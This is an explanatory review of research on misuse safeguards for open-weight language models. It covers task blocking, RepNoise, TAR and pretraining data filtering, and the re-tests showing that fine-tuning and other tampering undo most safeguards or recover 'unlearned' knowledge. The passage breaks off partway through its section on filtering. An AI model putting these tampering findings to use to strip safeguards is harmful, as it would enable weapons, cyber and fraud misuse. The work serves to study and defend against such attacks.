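# Do misuse safeguards tested on small AI models carry over to frontier systems?

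## Open weights, misuse safeguards and the models used to test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Misuse safeguards are the measures developers take to stop a model from helping people commit harms such as fraud, cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Most of these measures fail or become easy to undo once strangers have the model, and researchers have spent several years looking for ones that last. In most of their experiments, they chose the harm in advance and used models far smaller than frontier systems, the most capable models at a given time. Anyone deciding whether to publish a powerful model needs to know how far the results apply to other harms and larger models, because a published model cannot be recalled.

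### Weights, training and release

Today's language models are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, and the parameter count is the usual measure of its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains how training sets the weights. In pretraining, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of data, such as radiology images for a medical tool. It adjusts the same weights by a similar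 process, usually for a small fraction of the cost.

That difference in cost causes the problem. Developers usually fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else with the weights can fine-tune it again.

Many companies keep their models' weights private. Customers send requests to the company's computers, where staff can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. The company's gpt-oss-120b, which has open weights, had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have taken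 down its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This is little disputed, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the same point in July 2026 in a statement rejecting a ban on open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of such models as a shared international interest, on the grounds that the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

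As Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and repost it for ordinary users to download. A safeguard therefore has to hold against the most capable people who would bother to attack it, even though most users lack the skill to remove it themselves. Open-weight models are also no longer weak. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the US frontier in July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

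### What developers must specify in advance

A misuse safeguard needs a specified misuse to target, meaning a harm that someone has described in advance precisely enough to give to the safeguard method as data, labels or a rule. Methods differ in the form of description they use and in how likely they are to keep working after release.

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) surveys the better-known methods: refusal training, filters around the model, unlearning, and training-data filtering. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposes task blocking. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces the version of removable modules most relevant here.

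| Safeguard | How it works | What the developer must specify | Once a user holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning on examples of declined requests, or on human ratings that favour declining | Harmful requests, each with the wanted response or a rating | Weak: a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, according to Tse and colleagues |
| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | A trained classifier or a written rule | No barrier to a user who wants it gone, since the filter sits outside the model |
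| Unlearning | Further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has | A dataset to forget and a dataset to retain | Weak so far: the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning by outside testers, according to Casper and colleagues |
| Task blocking | Training that makes the model hard to adapt to one chosen harmful task | A dataset for the harmful task and one for a task to preserve | Designed to hold, but the first evidence comes from a single very small model |
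| Pretraining data filtering | The developer removes text on a chosen subject before the model's first training | A rule or classifier that finds nearly all the relevant text | The most durable so far, though a user can still supply the missing text in a request |
| Removable modules | Pretraining steers each sensitive subject into its own part of the network, which the developer can delete | Subject labels on the training data | A module deleted before release is absent from the download; evidence stops at 5 billion parameters |

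The last column follows largely from a distinction that Siddiqui and colleagues draw between suppressing an ability and removing it. Refusal training leaves the ability in the weights and trains the model not to show it. A filter does not change the weights. Unlearning aims to remove the ability, but several teams have found traces of the supposedly lost knowledge that later training brings back. A model that was never trained on the relevant text has much less knowledge for later training to bring back.

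Safeguards described as "durable" are only relatively so. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, which means developers can influence only how difficult this is. They estimate that even an attack using thousands of fine-tuning steps might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would be a greater obstacle for an attacker.

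Filtering the training data is the safeguard that best survives a model's release, but it also requires the most foresight from the developer. Siddiqui and colleagues note that it works only if the developer identifies almost every document that contributes to the unwanted ability, whereas methods that retrain a finished model can often work with an incomplete sample. Written rules require less foresight, because one sentence can forbid a whole class of harm, such as any help with fraud. But they survive release less well, because developers mostly apply them through filters and through standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, and a person running the model at home can remove both.

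Roland and colleagues compared data filtering with removable modules when some of the training data is unlabelled. They trained models of 800 million parameters on general text plus four sensitive subjects, then repeated the training with labels on only half of the data. Their score is the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same skill at predicting text on the removed subject, so 1 means that nothing is gone and lower is better. With half the labels missing, data filtering scored 0.85 and removable modules 0.60. They think this is probably because a module that has begun to specialise in a subject keeps absorbing unlabelled text about it, while filtering lets that text into the main network.

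This result is encouraging for modules, but narrow. The missing labels belonged to subjects that someone had already thought of and given a module, so the experiment could not show what happens with a subject that nobody listed. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in task blocking, where they assume the harmful use is "known and defined".

### Coverage and size are separate questions

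Relying on a published safeguard experiment to release a large model could go wrong in two ways. The harm that eventually occurs may differ from the one in the experiment, and a safeguard built for one specified misuse may not cover others (the question of coverage). The released model will also usually be much bigger than the one tested, and a result on a small model may not hold for a large one (the question of size).

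A safeguard can keep working as models grow and still leave other kinds of misuse unblocked. Suppose a developer deletes every document about lockpicking from the training data to hinder burglars, and the resulting model can't help pick a lock, whether it has 50 million parameters or 100 billion. The large model will still draft a letter that cheats a pensioner out of her savings, because the developer didn't filter out documents about fraud.

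A safeguard that works on a small model can also fail on a larger one. A small model might learn to decline burglary requests and, without further training, also decline requests for help with fraud and blackmail. That would be good coverage. But the result would not carry over to a model a thousand times larger if that model returned to its old behaviour after ten training examples, when the small one took ten thousand.

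Researchers already treat extending safeguards to larger models and extending them to new datasets or kinds of harm as different problems. Henderson and colleagues list larger models and related but new datasets as separate entries in their future work. Casper and colleagues list one open problem on how the effect of data curation differs between categories of harm, and another on how to extend curation to other languages, media, and data and model sizes. A study can make progress on one of these problems and contribute nothing to the other, and readers can easily mistake a good result on model size for general reassurance.

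Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a large model may rebuild a missing ability by combining the harmless facts and reasoning steps that remain. If so, some harms will be possible only with large models, and testing small ones cannot show whether a safeguard prevents those harms. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. Greater size could instead make filtering more effective. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, filtering had a greater effect on larger models, up to the largest size they tried.

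### Proxy tasks and the sizes of the test models

Many of the experiments use a proxy task, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one, such as ordinary medicine in place of the biology of weapons. Henderson and colleagues blocked a model from inferring a person's gender from a professional biography. Roland and colleagues began with children's stories, where the "sensitive" subjects were themes such as alien encounters. They then used published papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as the programming language Lisp. They chose Lisp because it is rarer than mainstream languages and so resembles a company's private code.

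Researchers use proxy tasks partly because small models are too weak to be dangerous. A model that can barely sort biographies by profession could not help anyone build a weapon even without a safeguard, so its failure to do so with one would not show that the safeguard works. The model can learn the proxy task, however, so a drop in its performance on that task is evidence that the safeguard had an effect.

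The other reason is that someone has to gather examples of a harmful task to block it or to check that it stays blocked. Henderson and colleagues point out that collecting such examples in one place carries risks, and that labeling them may affect the labelers' well-being. A dataset of Lisp programs poses neither problem, and other teams can download it and repeat the experiment.

Testing with a proxy for dangerous knowledge requires another inference, in addition to those about coverage and size, because the proxy may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Lisp, for example, has its own syntax, and a model can lose its knowledge of Lisp while remaining good at other programming languages. In cybersecurity, however, attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list that overlap among the unsolved problems for filtering. Roland and colleagues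 concede that clean separation may be impossible with any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily. They also scored their models on predicting text, which is a good guide to many abilities but does not test whether a person could do harm with the model's help.

The smallest model in the evidence, BERT-tiny from the task-blocking experiment, has two layers and 4.4 million parameters (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019, *Well-Read Students Learn Better*). Roland and colleagues used a 26-million-parameter model for the children's stories and a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters for the realistic subjects. Other experiments with filtered training data used models of up to 1.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest models are released open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion. It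 is about 27,000 times as large as BERT-tiny and about 17 times as large as the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the gap in training compute is even wider.

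## Safeguards added to a finished model: first experiments and re-tests

Filtering the training data means repeating pretraining, the expensive part of building a model. Developers who already have a finished model would rather modify it, so many researchers have looked for an extra round of training that leaves a model useful but hard to fine-tune for harm. They started with BERT-tiny and within two years had moved on to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Other teams then re-tested the best-known methods, often on the inventors' own published models, and found that small changes to the test removed much of the protection.

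### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues circulated their paper on task blocking in 2022 and published it in 2023. They argued that developers should expect weights to get out eventually. Meta, for instance, restricted access to its Llama model, but someone leaked it. Once that happens, only a safeguard inside the weights is left. It can't make a harmful task impossible, but it can remove the head start that pretraining gives. An attacker gains nothing by downloading a model that is no better a starting point for the harmful task than a network with random weights.

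They expressed this as a measure of data cost:

gain(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here θ denotes the pretrained model's weights, θʳ random weights, and Dₙ a set of n examples of the harmful task. The method f adapts a model to those examples, and M is the adapted model's score. Each "max" means that the attacker tries many methods from a set F and keeps the best result. If 100 examples bring the pretrained model to 75% accuracy and the random network to 60%, pretraining gives the attacker a gain of 15 points. Blocking succeeds if the gain, averaged over several values of n, is zero or below.

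The measure suits an attacker who has little data. If data is plentiful, even a randomly initialized network may learn the task, and the pretrained model mostly saves computation. For that case, Henderson and colleagues defined a second measure, the computation saved in reaching a given score, but left it for later work.

Removing all of the advantage that pretraining gives is much harder for a capable model than for a weak one. A randomly initialized network can learn to sort biographies fairly well, so on that task a safeguard has only a modest advantage to remove. But no such network will learn to write a working program, or even a sentence, from a few hundred examples. To bring a frontier system down to that level on a harmful task, a developer would have to destroy nearly everything the system knows that is relevant to the task, including English. Teams that later worked on larger models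 pursued the easier goal of making safeguards survive a certain amount of fine-tuning.

### Training against a simulated attacker

The algorithm in the paper is meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Meta-learning usually means searching for starting weights from which a model will learn new tasks quickly. MLAC searches for weights from which a model will learn one particular task badly. It needs a dataset for the harmful task and another for the task to preserve, and it repeats the following steps:

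1. It picks a way of fine-tuning from a small set and applies it to a temporary copy of the model. In this inner loop the copy trains on the harmful task for K steps.
2. After each of those steps, it measures the copy's loss on other harmful examples. Loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse.
3. In the outer loop it returns to the original weights and adjusts them in the direction that would have made those K losses higher.
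4. In the same adjustment it lowers the model's loss on the task to preserve.
5. It also improves the simulated attacker, changing the attacker's output layer and learning rate so that the next attempt will be stronger.

The outer loop therefore minimizes the loss on the desired task minus the average of the K losses on the harmful task. Without the first term, the algorithm could succeed simply by making the network perform badly on both tasks.

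MLAC also corrects for a problem with tasks that have only two possible answers, where a model can get a very high loss by always choosing the wrong one. An attacker could then reverse every answer and be right each time. MLAC therefore recalibrates the simulated attacker's output before measuring the loss, so that consistently wrong answers no longer produce a high loss.

### The biography experiment

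Henderson and colleagues tested task blocking on a public collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They chose profession as the task to preserve and gender as the task to block, because a state could use automatic identification of a group to persecute it. Task blocking can only help where pretraining makes the harmful task easy. With the original texts, pretraining gave almost no advantage, because a random network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples. The team therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", after which the pretrained model did have an advantage.

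They trained BERT-tiny with MLAC for 50,000 steps and then attacked it by fine-tuning. For each amount of data, they ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings, and they repeated this search six times with different random seeds and samples. They chose the attacker's settings using the whole evaluation set, which is more help than a real attacker with little data would have.

The blocked model ended up almost exactly as good as a random network at identifying gender, whatever the amount of data. A simpler method called adversarial censoring, which removes information about the harmful task but doesn't simulate fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. The simulation evidently made the difference, and 16 simulated steps in training were enough for the model to resist up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The model also remained good at identifying professions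 and needed fewer examples to do so than ordinary BERT-tiny, but this comparison favors it because MLAC had trained it on that task.

The paper is a careful demonstration and does not oversell its results. It assumes a known harm, and it leaves others to test larger models, related datasets and stronger attackers, and to find out whether a blocked model can still learn harmless tasks other than the one it was trained to keep. It also warns that a safeguard of this kind could make people overconfident.

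### Three methods for models a thousand times larger

In 2024 three teams published methods for chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only one of the methods simulates an attacker.

The earliest of these safeguards was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Unlearning methods try to remove one subject (the forget domain) from a model while preserving everything the model should still do well (the retain domain). RMU disturbs the signals inside some of the network's layers when the model reads text from the forget domain, and keeps them as they were for other text. The same paper introduced the WMDP questions, 3,668 multiple-choice items on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself, so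 they are also a proxy. Guessing scores 25%.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) then introduced RepNoise, a method meant to remove harmful knowledge, not just suppress it. The training makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, preserves its performance on harmless text, and pushes the internal signals that harmful text produces towards random noise in every layer. The depth seems to matter, since the model had no protection at all when the researchers left the first ten layers out of this training.

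The RepNoise paper applied its defence to Llama-2-7B-chat and attacked the model with 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after the attack, and the defended one between 0.08 and 0.13. The defence lowered scores on general benchmarks by two points at most.

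Rosati and colleagues also tested whether the defence covered kinds of harm it had not been trained on. They left five categories out of its training data, including crime, privacy and violence, and then fine-tuned the defended model on harmful examples from those categories. It scored no more than 0.14, against 0.40 to 0.81 for the undefended model, so the defence did extend to the withheld categories. But it failed when the attacker's examples came from a different collection of harmful questions, and a defence built on questions and answers gave no protection against training the model to produce toxic text. The resistance may have depended more on the source and format that the withheld categories shared with the training data than on any general notion of harm. The team acknowledged that a defender is unlikely to have data that closely resembles an attacker's.

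In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used the simulated attacker from task blocking to defend against tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal workings that undo a safeguard. For their method, TAR, they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about 1,800 times as large as BERT-tiny.

The older objective from MLAC, which trains the model to raise the simulated attacker's loss, did not transfer well. The attacker did badly for a few steps and then quickly recovered. A different objective worked better. It trains the model so that, when attacked, it spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over the possible next words whenever it reads text from the forget domain. With this objective, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout its run.

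TAR has two stages. The first applies an ordinary unlearning method similar to RMU. The second reinforces the unlearning over 750 rounds of training against simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each, while another loss term keeps the model's behaviour on the retain domain close to what it was. The team then tested the result with up to 26 tampering set-ups, many of which were not used in training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions, with the figures after tampering averaged over all the set-ups.

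| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before tampering | RMU, after | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Before tampering, RMU appeared about as effective as TAR, but tampering removed nearly all of RMU's effect. TAR held up far better on average, but it lowered accuracy on general knowledge by about 11 percentage points, and the team reported that it was less reliable against some forms of fine-tuning not included in its training. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, 64% of harmful prompts succeeded, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

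Tamirisa and colleagues now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper had claimed up to 5,000.

### Hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They assembled facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had a model unlearn all of them. Then they retaught it 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If it answered those 157 more accurately than chance, some of that knowledge must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

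Each method's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For RMU and two other methods, the rate was at least 88%, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model. Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to ruin the model's performance on other subjects, retraining brought back most of the "forgotten" facts. Retraining a RepNoise model supplied by the method's inventors recovered as much as retraining the original model without RepNoise.

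They also fine-tuned the model on random, made-up birthdays and then had it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate fell below 35%. Facts a model has just learned in fine-tuning seem easier to erase than facts it learned in pretraining. A developer who tests unlearning on planted facts, as a safe and convenient proxy, could therefore conclude that it works when it would fail on real knowledge.

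A high recovery rate in this test proves that knowledge was hidden, but when the rate is low, another method might still find the knowledge. The test also requires knowledge that can be split into separate facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming would be hard to split into independent pieces, and many forms of misuse depend on skills.

### Repeating the original tests

The most damaging re-test, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), was also the least ambitious. It used only the kinds of attack that the inventors of RepNoise and TAR had claimed their methods could resist, and it tested the models those inventors had released. Peter Henderson, who had proposed task blocking, was on the team.

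The re-test of RepNoise began with the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples. The original test had always used the same order, so its result never varied. The re-test shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The defence failed more consistently when more widely used training software replaced the original code.

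TAR fared similarly. The original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times. The published numbers were within the range they found, but each attack's best run reached more than 60%, close to the level of the model before TAR. The best run matters because an attacker who fails once can easily try again.

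The first TAR model they examined still had the knowledge, even without any tampering. It scored at chance on the standard test, but above 45% when they laid the questions out differently and let it answer in its own words. TAR's inventors had meanwhile found biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a corrected model. It no longer had this fault, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

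Qi and colleagues also measured abilities that the original paper had not covered. The corrected model's score fell from 74% to 5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and from 55% to 21% on a programming test. The original paper measured general ability mainly with multiple-choice questions, on which the loss was about 11 points, so it missed most of the damage. A safeguard that weakens a model this much is hard to recommend even if it works, since few people would choose to use the model.

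Blocking one specified misuse with TAR could also make others easier. The TAR model that had unlearned biological weapons knowledge answered other harmful requests more often than the original model did. The share it answered rose from 4% to 19% on one set of requests and from 22% to 32% on another. The team suspected that the new training had partly overwritten the earlier refusal training.

### Broader tests in 2026

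Each of these re-tests covered a few methods with its own procedure. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, built a common test bench and ran 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters through nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering, they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general benchmark. Some tampering wrecks a model, and without this limit, a model that agrees to every request but can no longer carry any out would count as a success for the attacker.

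Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. In its worst result, every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale that reflects how fully a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. The most effective of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the model with TAR scored only 0.18 on the general benchmark, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

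Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference to the average result on the two chat models. TAR slightly improved the average result on only one of the three models.

They did find some protection against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After they tuned one defence, Booster, for exactly this situation, harmfulness on one model was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Such a defence could be useful even if it will not stop anyone determined, because people who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident.

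Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, varied only how long the attacker trains. They built six defences on each of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them for 3,375 steps, measuring harmfulness and general ability along the way. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale of 0 to 1, though the smallest rise was only 0.02. On Llama-3.1, in the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose over about the same stretch of training as it did without a defence, so the defences also did little to delay the rise.

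The one real exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, in every setting tested. However, the defended Zephyr had a general score of only 0.43 at release, against 0.66 for the ordinary version. On another model, Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.36 under the same defence, and the model lost much of its general ability. Zloczower and colleagues add that 3,375 steps is a limited budget, and that they can't tell whether VAA would have held for longer.

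Casper and colleagues note that research on tamper resistance has mostly examined fine-tuning, though someone with the weights can tamper with a model in other ways. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested defended models against simpler methods that involve no fine-tuning. These methods raised attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but a model already has a good deal of knowledge from pretraining.

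### Why first claims tend to shrink

Much of this was already implicit in the original definition of task blocking. In the formula for data cost, the attacker picks the best method from the set F, which in principle contains everything an attacker might try. MLAC can't train against all of F, so it samples from a much smaller set. The first tests of the defence often use methods similar to the ones it was trained against. Later testers use other methods from F, as a real attacker would, and the claim has to be narrowed because the first tests covered only part of F.

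Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences, including MLAC, RepNoise and TAR, by the assumption each makes about the attacker. Some protect the model only against changes of limited size. A second group scrambles the internal signals that harmful text produces in the model as released. A third, which includes MLAC and TAR, trains against a short simulated attack. The rest tie harmful learning to a loss of general ability, so that an attacker ends up with a useless model. In all fifteen, the developer fixes the assumption before release, but the attacker doesn't have to abide by it. Simulating longer attacks doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker sees the finished model and can train for longer still. Some researchers are still pursuing this approach, as the title of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) indicates.

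This makes the BERT-tiny result, where 16 simulated steps protected against 1,000 real ones, look unusual. It may reflect a simple task or weak attackers. No re-test described here used the original biography model, so the result may well be correct for that model and task.

The TAR figures in the table above are means over as many as 26 tampering set-ups, so a low mean can hide a few complete failures. For a model that anyone can download, the highest figure matters, not the mean, because an attacker needs only one set-up that works and, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, can then share the result with everyone else.

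Limited claims can still be useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough. Qi and colleagues ask developers of safeguards to be equally specific about which modifications they tested and for how long. But according to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, when outside testers could confirm only several hundred.

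### The part that size played

RepNoise and TAR failed their re-tests on the same models on which they had first succeeded, but under different attacks. Their failures therefore don't show that small-model results break down on larger models. The step from BERT-tiny to Llama-3-8B doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the method, the task and the kind of model also changed. Tamirisa and colleagues had to modify MLAC substantially before they could run it on a modern language model.

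There is little direct evidence from models above 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, neither of which had an added defence. The same kind of tampering brought them to 0.86 and 0.93 on the harmfulness scale, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. A second kind, tried only on Qwen, gave almost the same result at both sizes. In these tests, ordinary safety training was no harder to undo in the larger models. The tests could not show whether TAR or VAA would do better or worse on a 70-billion-parameter model.

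Developers would also need a reason to pay for that experiment. A method like TAR has to simulate fine-tuning attacks on the full model repeatedly during training, and each simulation costs more as the model grows. None of these re-tests found a defence that resisted determined tampering at 8 billion parameters without a large loss of ability. Success at 100 billion would therefore have to come from something that large models do differently, and nothing in the results so far shows what that might be.

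## Models trained from scratch on filtered data

All the defences described so far start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, and much of it usually came back in re-tests. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to stop a model from learning it at all. This is expensive to study because a fair comparison needs at least two models trained from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. In August 2025, two teams published such comparisons for weapons-related knowledge, one mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the other from Anthropic.

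### Why missing knowledge may be harder to restore

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying abilities. It tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour, a "wrapper", which a little more fine-tuning removes. That would explain why refusal training and unlearning fail so quickly. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, which requires documents that contain it.

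*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than suppressed knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained models to copy the outputs of a model that had never been trained on a certain subject. If the copying model had already been trained on the subject, it stopped showing that knowledge, but retraining easily restored it. Restoring the knowledge was much harder when the copying model had started from random weights. Both kinds of model were trained to match the same outputs, so their behaviour at release would have been a poor guide to how well they would resist retraining. The models were small, with at most 500 million parameters, and the retraining attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

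A filtered model can still read English and has learned plenty of ordinary biology from the remaining text, so it will learn from a virology paper much faster than a network with random weights would. Henderson and colleagues would have counted that as a failure of task blocking, since pretraining still gives the attacker a large head start. Researchers who study filtering set an easier standard. They measure how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match one trained on the unfiltered data.

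### The Deep Ignorance filter

For their forget domain, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. The team used these papers to build a filter with two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were much rarer in general biology. A document with two or more of these terms goes on to the next stage. About 92% of documents have fewer and stay in the training data.
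2. **Classifier.** ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each flagged document. The filter deletes those that score above a threshold.

In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier is meant to recover those harmless documents, so leaving it out makes the filter stricter. The team's "strong filter" therefore uses the blocklist alone. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak filter" adds the classifier in the final stage only, and removed 5.0% of documents there. Both filters delete whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

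The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models were trained on a little of their text twice, to make up for what the filter had removed. Since the models differed only in their data, any consistent difference in their scores should come from the filter. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter needed only 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The project's pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000.

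The filter's developers also had an unusually exact description of what to remove. They based the blocklist on papers from the makers of the test, who had drawn their questions from similar papers. A developer with only a rough idea of the harm would not have such a collection.

### Separating knowledge from test-taking skill

Each WMDP question has four options, and a model can often choose correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and each model got between 50% and 55% right. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right, nearly a third of the total, and kept the other 868.

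A second version of the test scores each answer separately instead of listing the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most likely answer as the model's choice. They leave out 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

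These precautions mattered because the strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the 405 guessable questions, which could easily have been mistaken for knowledge that survived the filtering.

Multiple-choice scores could also understate what a filtered model knows, because the filter might have removed multiple-choice exercises along with the biology. To check, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

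### How much knowledge filtering kept out

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three main models. Guessing scores 25% on both versions of the biology test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain: WMDP biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Forget domain: WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
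| Retain domain: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Retain domain: PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| Retain domain: LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Retain domain: HellaSwag (likely continuation of a scene) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. With the options visible, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, and filtering cut that margin by between two fifths and a half. Performance in the retain domain hardly fell. The accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the team was surprised how little harm came from removing around a tenth of the documents. They came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

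However, the unfiltered model was not strong. The team trained it only far enough to reach 50% on the full set of biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size with far more training, scored 65% on the questions where the unfiltered model scored 43%. A filter for a better model has to keep out more knowledge, and we can't tell from this experiment how well it would do.

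Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some by having one version of Claude answer harmless science questions and another, without the usual refusals, answer WMDP questions.

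The team compared six ways of detecting harmful text using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest at 0.96, but running it over the whole dataset would have cost too much. The team instead used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

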